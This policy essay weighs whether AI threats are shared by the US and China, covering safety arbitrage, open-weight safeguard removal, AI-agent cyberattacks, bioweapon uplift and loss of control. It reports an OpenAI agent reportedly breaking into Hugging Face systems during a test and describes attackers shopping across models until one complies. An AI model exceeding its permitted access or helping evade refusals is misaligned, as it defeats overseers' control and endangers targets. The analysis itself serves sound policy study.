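# Are AI Security Threats Shared by All States? The Case for US-China Cooperation on AI Risk

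## The argument and the background to it

Many officials, company heads and researchers argue that some dangers from artificial intelligence (AI) threaten every country, and that the United States and China should therefore work together against them, even while they compete over the technology. The argument has supporters in both countries. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese experts, writes that the two countries share a national interest in preventing AI-enabled attacks on their infrastructure and their public. The Chinese scholar Qi Haotian replies in the same collection that preventing such harm is not a concession to a rival. President Xi Jinping, visiting Washington in September 2026, spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*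 (2026).

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Some AI threats would harm both countries, and everyone else as well.
2. Neither country can protect itself from those threats alone.
3. Each country would gain more from joint action than it would give up to its rival.
4. A form of cooperation exists that both countries could carry out and trust.

The conclusion needs all four premises. Premise 1, that an AI catastrophe would kill Americans and Chinese alike, does not by itself show that the two governments must cooperate, though people often argue as if it did. Both countries also have earthquakes, for example, but each can write its own building code. A common danger calls for joint action only if separate action falls short, which is what premise 2 adds. Premise 3 fails if a joint safety project would teach the rival's military more than it would protect either country, as it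 might. Premise 4 is needed because two governments can both want a deal but be unable to tell whether the other side is keeping it. O'Hanlon, another contributor to the collection, points out that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that made older weapons easier to control.

Someone can accept some of the premises without accepting the rest. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that "both sides have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe", which is close to premise 1. But she also said that both value AI for global competition, and that this makes aggressive joint action very difficult. The premises can also hold for one threat and fail for another, so anyone making the argument has to make it separately for each threat.

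### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its abilities lie in its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which lets them refuse requests, watch for abuse and cut off users. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it, modify it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimates that removing the safeguards from one leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

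An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it act as well as answer. It can run programs, use websites and take many steps toward a goal with little supervision. Much of the worry about cyberattacks concerns agents. Chan describes hundreds or thousands of them searching a target for security holes in parallel and writing new code as they go to get past its defences.

The debate concerns two kinds of danger. In the first, people use AI to do harm. They are often non-state actors, meaning individuals or groups, such as criminal gangs and terrorist networks, that act for no government. AI gives them uplift, which is the extra ability to do harm beyond what they would have without it. A model that recites a textbook gives a trained chemist no uplift, though it may give a beginner some. Chan fears that abilities once limited to sophisticated militaries could pass to small groups with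 no expertise. Chan adds that such groups can choose whichever AI system in either country has the weakest safeguards, a practice known as safety arbitrage. If they can, strict rules in one country do little good without similar rules in the other, which is one of the main supports for premise 2.

The other kind of danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes, without any human attacker, in a way they cannot readily stop or correct. The analysts who spoke to ABC News agreed that an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction would devastate both the US and China, but disagreed about how likely one is.

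Finally, diplomats distinguish two tracks of talks. Track I talks take place between governments, and they produced the September 2026 agreement to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Track II talks bring together experts who have no mandate from their governments. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, and the essays by Chan, Qi and O'Hanlon came out of it. Participants can suggest ideas that no official could yet propose, but they cannot commit anyone to anything.

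### Why these two countries

Chan singles out the United States and China because their laboratories develop the vast majority of the top models and the most powerful computing clusters are in the two countries. The claim about models is well supported. Stanford University's latest AI Index lists 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). The claim about computing is far truer of the United States than of China.

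*Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, uses customs records to work out where AI chips end up. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States, about 10% to China (including the chips it makes itself), and some 18% to all other countries together. China's share is smaller when counted by owner. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies held just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and their share had been falling.

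The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all China's computing power. The difference in scale between the two countries still shows in individual data centres. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), by Epoch AI, estimates that the Chinese company Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

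The case for including China rests mostly on its models, which are much closer to the American ones than its stock of chips would suggest. The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. One measure is how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. Epoch AI found that, by this measure, Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, and that every leading model had been American. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring of 2026. In July CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had released in June, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of six months.

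Chinese commentators tend to quote smaller numbers. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap shrank from 9% in May to about 3% by the autumn. In the same article, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University puts the gap at two to three months. The percentages are hard to use, partly because they depend heavily on which tests go into the average. The article also reports that Stanford measured a gap of only 2.7% in March, two months before Bloomberg's 9%. A small percentage can also correspond to a long delay. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch's index, 5% below GPT-5.2's 152.0. But OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already scored 146.8, so the Chinese model was more than seven months behind.

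Progress is uneven across skills too. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model beat the best public American ones in a test of front-end coding (the visible part of websites), and the headline was Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Yet UK AISI and CAISI, in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found it significantly weaker at hacking tasks than the newest frontier models. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

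The gap matters most for security in hacking, where American estimates of it disagree, though less than they seem to. The chairs of the two House committees wrote in November that nobody could still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's report that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack programs about as well as Mythos Preview, which its American maker had held back from general release five months earlier. Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months after comparing Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with the best closed models on a set of cyber tests (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Both the five-month interval and Barry's estimate are consistent with a lag of roughly half a year, which fits most of the evidence from 2026. Zhang's estimate of two to three months is the outlier.

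A dangerous ability that appears first in an American laboratory may appear in a Chinese one only about six months later. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone could then use it. UK AISI treats the delay as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before similar abilities spread without the same safeguards. The United States can choose how to use that time, but it cannot decide by itself what happens afterwards. China, for its part, can do nothing by itself about the models that American companies release.

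### The rivalry and the three camps

The governments that would have to cooperate treat AI as a contest. Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China but has loosened its restrictions. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip, and a rule of January 2026 allows such exports case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) estimates that the rule allows exports of up to a million chips. Beijing answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths. The House committees accuse major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models and copy their abilities, and their report has an annex on Zhipu and the cyber force of the Chinese military. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that chip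 controls and a crackdown on copying could widen the gap between American and Chinese models to as much as nine months. Both countries see AI as a source of military and economic strength, and AI development is widely described as a race. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump said in September 2026, the same month he received Xi, as ABC News reported. Even as he announced a precautionary slowdown that month, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

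Three camps have formed over what to do. The first wants a broad agreement between the two powers. O'Hanlon gives a reason for one, which is that efforts to stop illicit uses of AI will probably succeed only if the major powers act with shared purpose instead of using the technology against one another. The second camp, which includes Chan and Qi, wants narrow technical cooperation on specific dangers, in small steps that can go ahead while the rivalry continues. The third thinks that a lead over China is the best protection and wants to keep the chip controls that preserve it. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, makes this case and calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029.

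Supporters of a broad agreement and of narrow cooperation can both accept all four premises, but they disagree about how much cooperation two rivals could carry out and trust. Those who rely on a lead over China mostly reject premise 3, because they count anything that helps China catch up as a loss. Some also doubt premise 2.

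## What it means for a threat to be shared

People who call an AI threat "shared" can mean at least four things. They may mean that it would hurt both countries (common exposure), that the same actor or failure endangers both (common source), that carelessness in one country raises the risk in the other (interdependence), or that both governments see the danger (common perception).

Countries often have common exposure to a threat without depending on each other to address it. Automation could put many office workers out of work in both the United States and China, but jobs in each country depend mainly on what its own employers do. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Beyond the AI Cold War* describes American and Chinese cities that face similar AI problems and arrive at similar answers. These cities can learn from each other, but none has to wait for the other country to act.

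Two countries can face a common source of danger without depending on each other. If both use a program with a bug, each can install the fix on its own computers. Interdependence can also exist without common exposure. If a gang uses a Chinese open-weight model to rob only Americans, the American risk depends on a Chinese developer's choices while China loses nothing. Two governments can also share a fear that is mistaken, or both overlook a real danger. These kinds of sharing can occur separately, except that a common source always brings some common exposure, though the damage may be very unequal.

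### A simple notation

Call the United States state 1 and China state 2. The expected loss of state i from a threat is

L_i = p(a_1, a_2) × d_i

Here a_1 and a_2 are the two states' safety efforts, p is the chance that the harm occurs, and d_i is the damage it would do to state i. Common exposure means that d_1 and d_2 are both substantial, though not necessarily equal. Interdependence means that p falls when one state increases its effort and the other's stays the same.

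The same p appears in both countries' losses, so the formula assumes the threat has a common source. Earthquakes in two countries, by contrast, would need a separate p for each country. Perception matters because governments act on their own estimates of p and d, which may differ from each other and from the true values.

An example with invented numbers shows how much one country's safety can depend on the other's safeguards. Suppose a terrorist group could build a pathogen with help from the best American or Chinese models. Its chance of success over ten years is 4% if either country leaves its models unguarded, and 1% if both guard them. If the resulting pandemic would cost the United States $10 trillion, the expected American loss falls from $400 billion to $100 billion when both countries guard their models. In this example, American safeguards reduce the expected loss only if China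 has safeguards too.

Most real threats are less stark, because a country's own effort usually achieves something. So premise 2, that neither country can protect itself alone, needs more than a little interdependence. It needs p × d_i to stay unacceptably high even when state i does everything it can. (The formula also leaves out efforts that reduce d, such as an early warning that lets hospitals prepare for an outbreak.)

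For the argument about cooperation, it is useful to call a threat shared if it would harm several states and its likelihood for each depends on what the others do. The first condition, exposure, supplies premise 1, and the second, interdependence, supports premise 2. Common perception is neither necessary nor sufficient for a threat to be shared, but two governments are unlikely to act together against a danger that only one of them sees.

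### Six cases

| Case | Would it hurt both countries? | Same actor or failure behind it? | Does one side's carelessness endanger the other? | Do both governments see the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI-run attack on a bank | Only if it spreads through the financial system | Often | Partly | Yes, when criminals do it |
| Runaway AI system | Yes, if the failure is large | Yes | Yes | Partly |
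| Deepfake that causes panic | Seldom | Seldom | A little | Yes, but they disagree about what counts |
| False alarm in a nuclear warning system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot output that one side calls subversive | No | No | In one direction | No |

A pandemic caused with AI's help is the clearest case of a shared threat. A contagious virus crosses borders no matter who made it, and its maker could have used either country's models. Governments also agree about this threat to an unusual degree. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, almost no government disputes that a capable model could help a terrorist design a pathogen. That agreement doesn't establish how much current models help.

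The bank is harder to classify. If AI agents empty an American bank, d_1 is large, but d_2 is close to zero unless the losses spread to Chinese institutions. The same gang could attack a Chinese bank next, perhaps with the same model, so China has some reason to help. But the bank's own defences lower p whatever China does. Whether the threat is shared also depends on who the attackers are. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that both criminal groups and state-associated attackers actively use general-purpose AI in their operations. If the attackers work for Beijing, the Chinese government is the source of the threat and does not want to reduce it.

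Whether a runaway AI system is a shared threat depends largely on the scale of the escape. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, recalls an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. An open-source Chinese model from Z.ai helped to contain it. An escape of that size does not endanger both countries, but a system that could copy itself across the world's networks would, whichever country's laboratory lost control of it. The other country could have done little to prevent the escape.

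A deepfake that starts a bank run in one Chinese city will probably do no harm in Ohio. Both governments fear this kind of event, but a single fake rarely hurts both countries unless it shows, for example, one attacking the other. The two countries' security is still somewhat interdependent, because people can make the fake with foreign software. Xiao suggests that the two countries use compatible systems for watermarking AI content and tracing its origin, which would help with fakes that cross the border.

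The false alarm may be the purest example of interdependence, though it involves no terrorist and no model that spreads. If a Chinese warning system wrongly reported an American launch, China's leaders might order a strike, and the United States would retaliate. Americans would die because of a fault in a Chinese computer, and no amount of spending on American warning computers would have prevented it. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so here too both governments perceive the threat. The danger extends beyond nuclear systems. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), Xiao warns that governments may increasingly mistake technical failures for hostile acts, and that this ambiguity could itself be destabilising in a crisis.

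The subversive chatbot shows why interdependence alone is not enough to make a threat shared. A 2024 Chinese standard for generative AI, translated in Wasil and Durgin's *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), lists incitement to subvert state power among the main security risks. It calls for suspending users who enter "illegal" or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. Beijing therefore sees an American model that answers freely and that people in China can download as raising China's risk. Washington sees the same answers as ordinary speech that does no damage, so it would see no benefit in working to lower p. The two governments disagree about d itself, and better evidence about AI would not settle that disagreement.

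The engineered pandemic, the false alarm and a large loss of control therefore meet the definition of a shared threat. The bank attack meets it in part, and the deepfake meets it only in unusual circumstances.

### Misuse, malfunction and systemic risk

Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, proposes that diplomats take their agenda from the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. China and other countries nominated members of its advisory panel, while the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back this one.

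Bengio and colleagues divide the risks into three categories. Malicious use covers scams and other crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliable answers to loss of control. Systemic risks are those that result from the widespread deployment of capable AI across society and the economy. The report discusses two of them, disruption of the labour market and the weakening of people's ability to make their own informed choices. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

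Xiao narrows the first category in passing, from malicious use to "misuse by nonstate actors". This makes the agenda easier, because two governments can discuss terrorists without discussing their own hackers. It also excludes some of the attacks each government worries about most. Xiao sees this category as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, starting with cyber and biological misuse. On malfunctions, Xiao wants the two sides to work toward common methods of testing models, classifying risks and reporting incidents.

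Xiao thinks systemic risks, such as those involving child protection, employment and education, may be the least politically sensitive of the three and the easiest place to show goodwill. That is plausible, but the sensitivity is probably low largely because the two countries are not interdependent on these issues. Chinese rules on children's use of chatbots place no burden on the United States and protect few American children. Talks about such rules could be a useful exchange of experience and might build some trust, but they are not evidence for premise 2.

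The three categories group dangers by cause, so each includes both shared and unshared threats. A medical chatbot that gives bad advice and a system that escapes human control are both malfunctions, but the first harms mainly its own users. The nuclear false alarm would also count as a malfunction, although it is so dangerous because of the military relationship between the countries. None of the report's eight risk headings is about military uses.

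American proposals can be narrower. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose limiting the talks to shared technical risks, such as cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, and excluding export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Excluding open-source policy may well keep the talks from stalling, but the release of open-weight models is one of the main ways one country's decisions change the other's risk.

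Chinese experts also divide the subject in other ways. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a Chinese framework that separates the risks inherent in models, data and systems from the risks of applying them. The second group includes "cognitive risks" and risks to cyberspace, the physical world and ethics. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written mostly by Chinese researchers with one co-lead from the University of Cambridge, uses five areas: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risks. The last area includes loss of control, deception and self-replication by AI systems. The report says that the first three areas already cause considerable harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe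 remain poorly understood. It deliberately excludes military uses. Its headings differ from those of Bengio and colleagues, but both include misuse and loss of control.

### What the policy documents have in common

Several groups of researchers have compared what the two countries publish about AI risk. Their work is evidence of common perception, but it cannot show whether a threat is shared in the other senses.

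*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) provides the most detailed count. It sorts every risk found in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, five Chinese regulations and two European laws into one list of categories. The American order covered 20 categories and the Chinese rules 23. The paper gives the number shared by all three jurisdictions as seven, but lists ten. These include automated decision-making, the unsafe operation of autonomous systems, privacy violations and discrimination. Only the Chinese rules covered disrupting social order, which includes subverting state authority. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a safety test based on the same categories, repeats that finding. Only the American order listed harm to workers.

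Most of the overlap therefore concerns matters that each country can regulate for itself. An American law against biased hiring software works just as well if China has none. The comparison is also outdated, because President Trump revoked the Biden order in 2025, as *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes, and moved federal policy toward competitiveness and innovation.

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for topics on which the two countries could talk. They analysed more than 40 policy and corporate documents from both countries, in the original languages, covering methods of governance and everyday problems such as poor reliability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises one of their findings about the gravest dangers. American laboratories define "dangerous capabilities" in their safety policies and test for them. Chinese laboratories acknowledged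 this practice but had not systematically adopted it, so on this point developers in the two countries agreed more about the danger than about how to respond.

Wasil and Durgin gathered public statements about extreme risks by officials and leading experts. They found concern in both countries about human-level AI, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves itself, and systems that escape control. The Chinese standard that warns of subversion also tells providers to be cautious with any model that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. In the United States, four senators warned that AI could help people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Both governments signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which names intentional misuse and unintended problems of control. But Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and by their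 own account their method was not systematic, so their findings show that such concern exists in both countries but not how common it is.

More recent statements suggest that the governments agree more firmly about misuse than about loss of control. According to Xiao, the American executive order and memorandum of June 2026 emphasise cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, military applications and malicious use. In a speech in Shanghai the next month, Xi also addressed malicious use, but he asked countries to keep AI under human control as well. The GCSP commentary lists cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control as four dangers that recur across governments, and describes loss of control as the most debated. Its evidence is a selection of laws and frameworks chosen to support a proposed global compact, which is weaker than a systematic count.

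States may also use the same word for different things. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tested this on American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. They recorded which words appeared in the same 15-word window as "safety", or as *anquan*, a Chinese word for both safety and security. They scored each pair of words 0 if the two appeared together only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always appeared together. The highest-scoring words in the American texts were "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342), while those in the Chinese texts were "stability" (0.242) and "evaluation" (0.226). Guo and Zhang conclude that the United States treats safety as an engineering property and China treats it as a matter of social order, so the two countries govern different things under the same name.

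The American half of that result rests on little evidence. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows, and because the 15-word window advances one word at a time, it covers every word 15 times. The top American score therefore seems to rest on a single use of the word, and the score for "reliability" on a similar count. The Chinese half is better supported. "Stability" is used about nine times in the Chinese texts, and *Bounding the Black Box* independently concludes that Chinese rules classify risk mainly by a system's power to shape political discourse. *How National Narratives Drive AI Policy* (2026) traces such differences to the stories nations tell about their identity and the government's role in technology, and if that is right, the differences will not go away quickly.

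Disagreement about what "safety" means matters much less when the subject is a specific ability, such as helping a beginner make a pathogen. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations of frontier risks have moved closer to American and British ones and use some of the same methods, according to research cited in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Two laboratories that run the same test can compare results even if their governments disagree about what a chatbot may say.

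## Attacks by criminals and terrorists using AI

Officials and researchers probably describe this threat as shared more often than any other. In January 2026, Chan listed seven ways non-state actors could misuse AI. They could run automated cyberattacks, fake videos and news reports, impersonate a victim's colleagues in tailored messages, and get help with biological or chemical weapons. They could also search public data for targets, rehearse an attack against simulated defences, and fly small drones that find and strike targets on their own. Chan adds that access to frontier models costs a few hundred dollars.

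Most of these attacks would hurt one country at a time. The main exception is biological weapons, which Chan singles out as particularly concerning.

Qi Haotian, replying to Chan, asks what makes such attacks dangerous and names five dimensions of risk:

1. the uplift that AI gives an attacker, relative to the attacker's own skills;
2. the scale and speed that automation allows;
3. the difficulty of attribution, which means working out who was responsible;
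4. the coupling of AI with other sensitive fields, such as biology;
5. weak governance, for example police forces and courts that cannot work together across borders.

Qi thinks the gravest risks come from AI combined with other conditions. AI tools for biological design are most dangerous where laboratories are poorly supervised, materials cross borders easily and practical know-how circulates online. On this view, a mediocre model in a badly governed setting may do more harm than the best model in a well-governed one.

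Zheng Lefeng, who also replied to Chan, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Zheng credits three things with keeping nuclear weapons away from terrorists. States tightly controlled the critical materials and technologies. Treaties and export rules made each government responsible for the companies, institutions and individuals on its territory. And the major powers agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng argues that governments cannot simply copy this system for AI, because AI is cheap, has many ordinary uses and is mostly in private hands.

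Some nuclear controls would transfer to AI better than others. Governments can agree that AI-assisted terrorism is unacceptable, and they can regulate the few companies that train frontier models. Physical control would be harder, because a model's weights can be downloaded and copied at almost no cost, whereas a country that gives away enriched uranium has less left. Zheng describes AI as a technology that is not centralised, while Chan stresses that two countries make nearly all the best models. Both are right, since few organisations can build a frontier model but almost anyone can use one. Governments therefore have most of their control before a developer releases a model.

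### How safety arbitrage works

Suppose a gang wants to use an AI model to break into a company's network. It asks an American model, which refuses, and the developer may close the gang's account. The gang then tries other models until one complies. If that model is as capable as the first, the refusal has only delayed the gang, perhaps by an afternoon. How much AI helps the gang depends on the most capable model that will comply, which may not be the most capable model in existence.

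An example with invented scores shows what each country's rules achieve. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on a harmful task, the best Chinese model 90, and the best model from any other country 60.

| Who restricts their models? | Best model that will help the gang |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 |
| China only | 100 |
| United States only | 90 |
| Both | 60 |

A Chinese restriction alone takes no points from the gang, an American one alone takes 10, and adding a Chinese restriction to the American one takes another 30. Each country's rule is more effective when the other has one too, which is the main argument for joint standards. The gang still has 60 points in the last row, which is why Zheng, who uses the term "security arbitrage", thinks an agreement between the two countries is necessary but far from sufficient.

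The table is a snapshot. With Chinese models about half a year behind, an American restriction alone also delays attackers by about that long.

Open weights make the problem worse because users can remove the safeguards. A determined attacker can therefore use an open-weight model whatever its developer intended, and the developer has no record of use to give the police. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights. A new agreement could cover only future releases.

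Chinese experts recognise the danger. Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) discuss it at length in a Tsinghua University report, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("The misuse of AI by non-state actors and its impact on international security"). In one chapter, Xiao accepts that open weights make misuse easier and harder to trace, but objects that closed models can also be misused and concentrate power in a few companies. Xiao would base release decisions on what a model can do. Developers could publish models with general reasoning and programming skills, but would restrict any with a proven ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

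Attackers can use models from their own country, and closed models as well as open ones. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* describes a campaign against South Korean financial institutions that the security company CrowdStrike uncovered. The attackers, who researchers believe were Chinese and motivated by money, stole sensitive data from two banks. They mainly used China's DeepSeek v4.1-flash, but also used two American products, Claude Code and Grok. Either the American safeguards missed the abuse, or the attackers used these products for steps that looked harmless. Shared rules for refusing requests would not fully solve either problem.

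### Cyberattacks in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

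Mythos Preview is a useful test of what one company can achieve alone. If the comparison the House committees cited is right, Anthropic's caution gave defenders little beyond about five extra months.

The best closed models have since moved well beyond Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks, and on December 1 it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the hardest one, which had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2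 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168.

The test conditions favoured the models. The testers had switched off the safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A public user of GPT-6.2 Astra would get refusals, and a real company might notice the intrusion. But if Chinese developers stay as far behind as usual, an open-weight model of similar ability may appear during 2027.

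The attacks criminals carried out in autumn 2026 did not need anything so advanced. Many used ARTEX, a free program built to test companies' defences with their permission. Cox (2026) explains in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* that a user can connect ARTEX to any language model, and it then creates a team of agents that each carry out part of the attack. According to the FBI, ARTEX can complete a break-in within a few hours.

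The author, who writes in Chinese under the name Autumn-27, released ARTEX in late July. CrowdStrike reported on October 7 that attackers were using it. The next day the author disowned the attacks and said that there would be no more public versions, but other people were already passing copies around. The internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 machines running ARTEX, TechRadar reports. About 650 belonged to two groups of identical machines, leaving some 815 distinct installations, and Censys stressed that not all of them were malicious. Independent copies of another tool, CyberStrikeAI, also remained available after hackers abused it and the company ThreatBook withdrew the open version, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

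Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed attackers' lower costs to tools such as ARTEX, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency said that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough but gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker couldn't already get. In Qi's terms, the NCSC saw a change in scale and speed more than in what attackers know how to do.

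Three weeks earlier, when the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned on November 3 of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents to come, experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The two statements may be compatible, because attackers could have been using agents to hunt for old mistakes, such as a forgotten password or key, while leaving most of the newly discovered flaws alone.

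Japan's figures are more dramatic. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, a roughly eightfold rise in the daily rate. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI, but the figure covers all unauthorised access, with or without AI, and one breach at a shared supplier can lead many customers to file reports.

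The American evidence has no comparable number. On December 5 the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been hitting organisations around the world, including governments and police forces, since at least October. (A Trump executive order tells agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI named neither the culprits nor the victims. The same week, the American cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

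This evidence supports premise 1 better than premise 2. Xiao writes in the Tsinghua report that no country can deal with AI-enabled cyberattacks alone. Yet the NCSC said that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and each country can improve its own practice without the other's help. The December test is the best reason to doubt that this will last, because the OpenAI models broke into a network that was well secured by ordinary standards. The NCSC titled its response to that test *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

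### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

If AI helped defenders as much as attackers, each country could answer the threat by buying better defences. There is some reason for optimism. Horne said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month. Current attack tools are also easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier.

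But a fix protects only those who install it. A hospital has to look after all of its machines, because an attacker needs only one that has been neglected. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). This is partly because attackers lose less from mistakes. A criminal loses little if an AI agent crashes the target's computers, but a defensive agent that shuts down the wrong system may stop a hospital from working. Chismon does not think autonomous defences are mature enough to rely on yet, and expects attackers to have the advantage at least in the short term.

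Sun Chenghao, a contributor to the report by Lu and colleagues, describes a similar asymmetry in counterterrorism. Extremists can produce propaganda in many languages for almost nothing, while governments have to pay for systems that detect and trace it. Sun concludes that the gap between terrorist groups and states is narrowing. That seems too strong as a general claim, because Sun's own examples show terrorists achieving little with AI.

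### Terrorism and biological weapons

Sun describes terrorists' use of language models as scattered and experimental so far. After the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, supporters of Islamic State Khorasan circulated a video in which an AI-generated newsreader announced the attack. Islamic State's media arm had already published a guide to using AI tools safely. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after weeks of conversation with a chatbot girlfriend that reinforced his violent fantasies. These cases involve publicity and persuasion, and AI gave none of the attackers a weapon they could not have obtained without it.

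Whether current AI makes a biological attack more likely is uncertain, and the answer depends on how researchers test for it. The simplest method is to question the models and have experts judge the replies. A December 2025 study published by the American research organisation RAND, which Xiao summarises in the Tsinghua report, used this method on three models from 2024 and found that they gave fairly accurate guidance on a difficult stage of making a virus. This method can show that the information is available, but not that a beginner could use it.

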